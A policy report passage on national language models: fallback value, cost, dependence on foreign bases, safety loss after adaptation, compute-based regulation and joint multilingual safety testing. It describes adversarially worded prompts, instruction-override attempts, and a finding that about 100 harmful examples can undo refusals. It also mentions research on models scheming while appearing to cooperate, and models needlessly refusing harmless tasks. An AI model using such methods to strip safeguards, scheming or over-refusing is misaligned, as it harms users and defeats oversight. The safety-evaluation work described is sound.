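A less accurate model can still be worth having as a fallback. Suppose a government service uses a foreign model that answers 90% of questions correctly and loses access to it for 19 days in a year. A home model would answer 60% correctly. These are the shares of the year's questions that the service answers correctly, if the questions arrive evenly:

- Foreign model with no fallback: (346 × 90%) / 365 = 85.3%
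- Foreign model with the home model as a fallback: (346 × 90% + 19 × 60%) / 365 = 88.4%
- Home model all year: 60%

The fallback is useful although it would be a poor choice for everyday use, where accuracy would matter more. One that answered 75% of questions correctly would raise the yearly figure only from 88.4% to 89.2%. The averages understate the value of a fallback for a hospital or an emergency service, where a complete stop could do more harm than a few weeks of weaker answers.

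However, a foreign open-weight model could also serve as the fallback, because a government can download it in advance and nobody can then delete that copy remotely. Such a model may also be more accurate than a national one, as Qwen3-8B was on Portuguese exams. The June order covered only two models, so Anthropic's customers could switch to its other models or to another company. A home-built model has a clearer advantage in a longer or wider cut-off, when foreign developers stop releasing new versions and the country needs people who can update the model it has.

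Whichever model a government chooses, it needs computers in its own country to run the model and copies of the documents it relies on. It also needs to connect the model to the state's software before a cut-off, or the model won't be much help during one. Staff should practise switching to it. Hosting a small model is fairly easy. Simplício and colleagues ran their tests of Amália on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and Dhīr can run on a phone.

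### The case against building one

Critics object to the cost of national models, which varies widely. Brazil planned to spend $200 million on one, according to Bondarenko and colleagues, while Amália's total budget is €7 million. Votee trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000. Ting argues that governments don't need the most powerful models.

The final training runs can be a small part of a model's total cost. Those for Amália's text version took about 26,000 hours of H100 chip time, which would cost less than $80,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Salaries, data preparation and earlier experiments usually cost much more, and spending continues after the launch if the model is to stay current. Ledo argues that the phase now beginning may be harder, because Amália has to win users, get regular maintenance and prove useful.

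A stronger objection is that national models don't remove dependence. In a 2025 presentation published by Arquivo.pt (2025), the Amália project argued that cheap fine-tuning of existing models increases strategic dependence and passes knowledge and data to third parties. Amália's own base is European, and some of its developers also worked on a later version of EuroLLM. But the team trained it on American chips and used foreign models at several stages:

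- Google's Gemma 3 27B helped translate training examples into Portuguese and wrote many of the answers.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote model answers to mathematical questions.
- A model from China's DeepSeek helped produce examples of safe behaviour.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded many of the test answers.

How much this matters depends on what the government fears. If the US stopped selling chips or blocked access to its models, Portugal could keep using Amália on the chips it already has, but it would have more trouble training a successor. A national model therefore offers more protection against a sudden withdrawal than against a long embargo.

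A government could get some of these benefits without building a model. It could publish local text, including laws, statistics and out-of-copyright books, in a form that any developer can use, which could improve the models its citizens already use. This would also help foreign companies, which is the transfer of knowledge and data that the Amália project warned about. Local tests are cheaper still, and a government could use them to choose between suppliers.

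Global developers already do some of this work. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia generated about 2.8 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, more than the 2 trillion that Sarvam says it used to train the Epoch Builder models. Nvidia then continued pretraining its open Super model on a mixture of such synthetic text and natural Indian text. India could have many of the language benefits without paying for the training.

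The generated text, though, comes from English documents that another model translated. It should improve a model's Hindi or Tamil but will contain few facts that only Indian sources record. In the Basque experiments, translated instructions improved grammar but not local knowledge. Indian archives and publishers could supply the missing facts to either an Indian developer or Nvidia.

A country can also commission a model from a foreign company. Gordon reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, released an Arabic model in September 2026 that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built. A government could require that the model reach a minimum score on local questions, that data be processed within the country, and that the government receive a copy of the parameters. The copy matters most for access, because a supplier that has promised continued service would still have to obey an export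 order from its own government.

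## What separate national models mean for safety standards

A government that builds or adapts its own model also becomes responsible for making it safe. Large AI companies have teams that train models to refuse harmful requests and test whether the refusals hold. A national project has to repeat this work with fewer people, often in a language that safety researchers have neglected. Some national developers documented no safety work on their 2024 models. Newer results look better, but the tests are not very reliable.

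### Adapted models that refused less often

Chae and colleagues tested safety as well as local knowledge. They gave the models ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm, each in 75 versions worded to get past refusals. Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer 15.6% of the time. The Thai and Nordic models, which are versions of Llama 3 8B with further training, did so about two to three times as often. Models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic market had rates from 32.2% to 73.6%.

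The extra training did not raise either model's score on local exams, so users took on the added risk without a visible gain in local knowledge.

The test was narrow and covered models from 2024. Each model gave 750 answers, but to only ten underlying requests, and all the adversarial versions came from one automated method. Another method might have ranked the models differently. Still, Llama and its adapted versions faced the same requests, and a rate two to three times as high is hard to attribute to chance.

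Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for the Thai and Nordic models. Mistral, Alibaba, Naver and LG described theirs, but it was unclear whether the same protections applied to later versions.

### Newer results from Southeast Asia and Bulgaria

A foreign model can be adapted without becoming less safe. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that SEA-LION, Singapore's family of adapted models, gave safe answers more often than the models it was built on in scenarios drawn from local culture. But eight of the ten models in that test were less safe in Southeast Asian languages than in English.

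*Schützen* (2026) describes a test of 12 models with nearly 4,000 prompts in Bulgarian. The team rewrote general prompts to fit Bulgarian names, events and customs, and added 315 on local subjects such as ethnic tensions and disputed history. About a quarter of the prompts were harmless questions that contained alarming words, to catch models that refuse too often. BgGPT-27B, a Bulgarian adaptation of Google's Gemma 2, gave safe answers 99.57% of the time, just behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at 99.92%. The smallest BgGPT, with 2.6 billion parameters, came last. The test did not include Gemma 2 itself, so it can't show whether the Bulgarian training made the model more or less safe.

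The near-perfect scores probably overstate how safe the models are. The team had people judge 1,462 of the Bulgarian answers and compared their verdicts with those of several automatic judges. One judge, Llama Guard 4, called almost every answer safe and still agreed with people 88% of the time, so only about 11% of the answers can have been unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 85.5%, and its average recall (the share of each group that it labelled correctly) was 58.4%. If s is its recall on safe answers and u its recall on unsafe ones, then:

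- (s + u) / 2 = 0.584
- 0.89s + 0.11u = 0.855

The solution is s = 0.93 and u = 0.24, so GPT-4.1 flagged only about a quarter of the answers that people considered unsafe. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did no better. With judges this lenient, a gap of 0.35 points between two models is very weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

### How adaptation weakens safety training

Safety training usually comes near the end of a model's development. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe replies, until it is likely to reply that way. Further training on text without refusals, such as ordinary Thai or Swedish pages, can weaken this behaviour, just as it can make a model forget facts.

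Refusals seem to be especially easy to lose. *SafeAnchor* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and that models tend to return to their earlier behaviour after further training. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and as few as 100 harmful examples can undo extensive safety training. The paper argues that repeated adaptation makes the problem worse, which is a concern for models such as Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, built on the already adapted SEA-LION.

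Some national developers may start from a model that has little or no safety training to lose. Companies often publish two versions of an open-weight model, one before chat training and one after. A developer that starts from the earlier version has to supply its own safety training. If its model is then less safe than the company's chat version, the gap reflects safety training the developer didn't add, rather than harm from the developer's further training.

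Refusals are also weaker in small languages before anyone adapts a model. *LSR* (2026), a paper on West African languages, cites an estimate that safety training cuts harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of digital text but only 20% in those with little. A model that answered 40 of 100 harmful requests before safety training would then answer 22 in the first group and 32 in the second. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Safety training mostly in English and Chinese could explain this, but so could translations that changed the meaning of the instructions.

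One possible remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training text, much as the Basque team mixed in English instructions, which probably limited forgetting. *BYOL* (2026) describes another, merging an adapted model's parameters with those of other versions. This helped keep the model's safety behaviour in English, but according to the paper it is probably not enough in other languages, and the paper suggests separate filter models for individual languages. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on up to 10,000 safety examples in Hausa. The evaluation includes harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would appear safe.

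### Fewer foundations than names

Many national models are adaptations of the same few foreign ones, most often Llama. The Thai, Nordic, Greek, Saudi, Nigerian and Basque models in earlier sections are based on Llama. Bulgaria's BgGPT started from a Mistral model and later moved to Google's Gemma 2.

National models are therefore more alike than their names suggest. A weakness in Llama's refusals may also exist in models adapted from it in half a dozen countries. A later fix by Meta wouldn't reach those models unless each developer repeated its own training on the new version. Good safety results for the base model also don't guarantee good results for the adapted one, as the Thai and Nordic models showed.

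National developers also share other tools. Portugal's Amália learned safe behaviour partly from examples that a DeepSeek model helped produce, and developers often use OpenAI's models to judge other models' answers. If a widely used judge model fails to detect a type of harm, safety tests in several countries could miss it.

### Which rules reach a small national model

The EU and South Korea reserve their strictest rules for models with a lot of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters in use at one time count. Applied to models from earlier sections, the formula gives these approximate figures:

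| Training run | Parameters in use | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting EuroLLM to make Amália (Portugal) | 9 billion | 107 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Luciole-8B (France) | 8 billion | 5 trillion | 2 × 10²³ |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

These are the main rules that could apply to such models:

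| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Adversarial testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity |
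| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | At least 10²⁶ operations | Assessing and reducing risks, monitoring incidents, reporting to the ministry |
| US commitments of 2026 | Agreement by a company | An internal safety team and an outside auditor |

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Luciole-8B is large enough to count as a general-purpose model, but the developer of a model that size needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data if the model has a free and open-source licence. None of the four training runs reaches the threshold for systemic risk, although Apertus-70B reaches about 60% of it. The largest models from a company such as Mistral may well exceed it.

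Developers who adapt someone else's model have even fewer duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, they count as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. EuroLLM-9B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit for adapting it into Amália was about 7 × 10²². The Amália team used about a twelfth of that. A developer that exceeds the limit is responsible only for its own changes.

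The amount of compute used to adapt a model is a poor guide to how much safety the adaptation removes. Training an 8-billion-parameter model once on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each could be enough to undo its refusals, and takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute someone would have to use to count as the provider of a new version of Llama 3 8B.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties start at a training-compute threshold ten times the EU's. Solar Open 2, developed in a government contest, used about a ninetieth of that amount. Other parts of the law apply to models of any size. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces, and "high-impact" uses such as medical care and loan screening require risk management and human oversight. The government has said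 it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that six US companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and apply only to these six companies. Audits at Meta or Google might make Llama or Gemma safer, but they don't cover what a Thai or Bulgarian developer does with the model afterwards.

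A small national model can be exempt from mandatory adversarial testing and incident reporting because it was trained with too little compute, because it is an adaptation of another model, or because its developer is not one of the six companies. Rules on particular uses can still apply, such as the EU's rules on hiring and credit scoring, which depend on a system's purpose and not its size. But those rules would not require anyone to check whether a general chatbot in Portuguese helps people commit fraud. In China, duties depend on a service's potential influence on the public instead of compute.

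### What the safety institutes found together

Some government safety institutes have tested models together across languages. In February 2025 government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

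Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model received which score. Scores in other languages were usually somewhat lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. Both models were worst at resisting attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best non-English language, by about 8 and 14 points.

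An automatic judge also scored the answers, and it disagreed with people on more than 5% of them in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

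A second exercise, in July 2025, tested models as agents that could use simulated tools such as email and file search. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. A large closed model passed 46% of them on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. These scores make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. In English, this happened on about 30% of the harmless tasks.

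The automatic judges did worse at evaluating agents than conversations. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the reviewers.

South Korea's institute ran extra tests in which larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception. This suggests that small national models may be less safe, but the evidence is limited because only automatic judges scored those tests.

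Neither exercise provides much direct evidence about national models. Of the models named in the first, only Mistral's came from a participating country with a sovereign model in its own language, and the models in the second were not named.

### Who ran the tests, and what became of the network

The institutes did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published records of three joint exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models. Kenya's institute translated prompts, judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The records do not show whether either institute chose this role. The tests included Hindi and Telugu, although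 India has no institute in the network.

An institute that only judges answers depends on someone else to produce them, so it can't easily repeat the test if its country updates a national model. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead part of an exercise.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore led its first testing exercise, which the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a "proof-of-concept". The US did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after it.

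In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK's role as coordinator. Two months later NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

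The network is still active, but it now produces more guidance than joint results. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first common document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), explains how outside evaluators should choose and run existing automated tests. It does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of agents, or how to interpret results, so it omits most of what the joint exercises had studied. The members plan to work on agent testing next.

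Some members also cooperate in pairs. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and to work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

The ten members are nine countries and the EU. The EU represents Portugal and Sweden, but India, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Nigeria and China are not members, although they all have national models.

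### What separate models cost and what they bring

More models mean more testing, though not in proportion to their number. Suppose evaluators gave each model 156 tasks per language, as in the July 2025 exercise. Testing five global models in 50 languages would produce 5 × 50 × 156 = 39,000 results. Testing 50 national models, each in English and its home language, would add 50 × 2 × 156 = 15,600, or 40% more. The increase is modest because each national model is meant for fewer languages. But people can make harmful requests in any language the model understands, including ones its developer never tested. Every new version also needs testing again.

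A more serious difficulty is that many small teams do this work. A university group that has just trained its country's first model may have no specialist in adversarial testing, and each group has to learn the same lessons for itself. Shared tools help, such as Moonshot, the open-source toolkit on which Singapore's institute ran the joint tests and published the prompts.

Countries also disagree about what safe behaviour is. In the joint exercise, Canada's institute had prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers for immigrants from Hong Kong living under Canadian law, so some of the prompts no longer described anything harmful. Such differences are legitimate because laws differ, but political differences are harder to accommodate. China's standard treats some criticism of the government as a safety risk, so a high Chinese safety score could partly reflect refusals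 that a buyer elsewhere would count as faults.

Better testing in local languages, which supporters of national models can cite in their favour, doesn't require a national model. Native speakers can test foreign models just as well, as they did in the joint exercises. They found many of the failures there, and the Bulgarian team wrote prompts that no translation of an English test would have included. A national developer adds the ability to act on the results. A team in Lagos can retrain its model after finding a problem in Hausa, while a foreign company with a hundred other languages to support may never do so.

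Regulators can also inspect a national model more closely. Outsiders can usually only send questions to a closed commercial model, which is not enough for many rigorous audits. A government that pays for a model can require access to its parameters, training data and earlier versions, and can make safety tests a condition of the grant without waiting for a new law. But the government also has a conflict of interest, because a ministry that has presented a model as a national achievement has little reason to publish bad results. A body that did not fund or build the model should therefore test it.

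The last argument is that a variety of suppliers limits the damage when one fails. This argument is strong for models trained from scratch, such as Apertus, but much weaker for ten adaptations of Llama, which may share the same flaws and still need ten separate safety checks.

### Standards that could work across borders

The most useful common rule would be to test every adapted model against its base before release. Developers would give both models the same requests, in English and in the home language, and publish both sets of results. The rule should apply to any public release, however little compute the adaptation took. Testing need not be expensive, as Chae and colleagues' comparison used 750 answers per model. Including harmless requests would show whether the adapted model had become safer by refusing needlessly.

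Countries could also agree on how to check automatic judges. NAAIMES already advises evaluators to compare the judges' decisions with human ones on a representative sample. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) has a more detailed checklist, which covers whether people checked at least some answers in every language, how well those people knew the language, and whether they had conflicts of interest.

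*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, shows that this is practical. Eighteen bilingual reviewers checked 3,000 answers, 5% of the total, against GPT-4o's verdicts. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between judge and human ratings, corrected for chance, averaged 0.64, which is fairly good on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters because most answers are safe, so a judge that approves everything can have high raw agreement with people, as Llama Guard 4 did in Bulgarian. Evaluators should also report what share of the unsafe answers the judge caught.

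Countries are unlikely to agree on a full definition of safety, but they could test models for a common core of harms, such as fraud, violent crime and breaches of privacy, and report any national additions separately. A buyer could then compare a Korean, an Indian and a Chinese model on the core without accepting each government's views on politics. Local teams would still need to write the test prompts, because a fraud that is typical in Kenya may make no sense in Japan.

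Finally, developers could state which model and version they started from, and whether it had already received safety training. Anyone who found a serious flaw in a base model would then know which national developers to warn. Governments could require all of this through grants and purchasing contracts, which would cover small models that fall below the compute thresholds.
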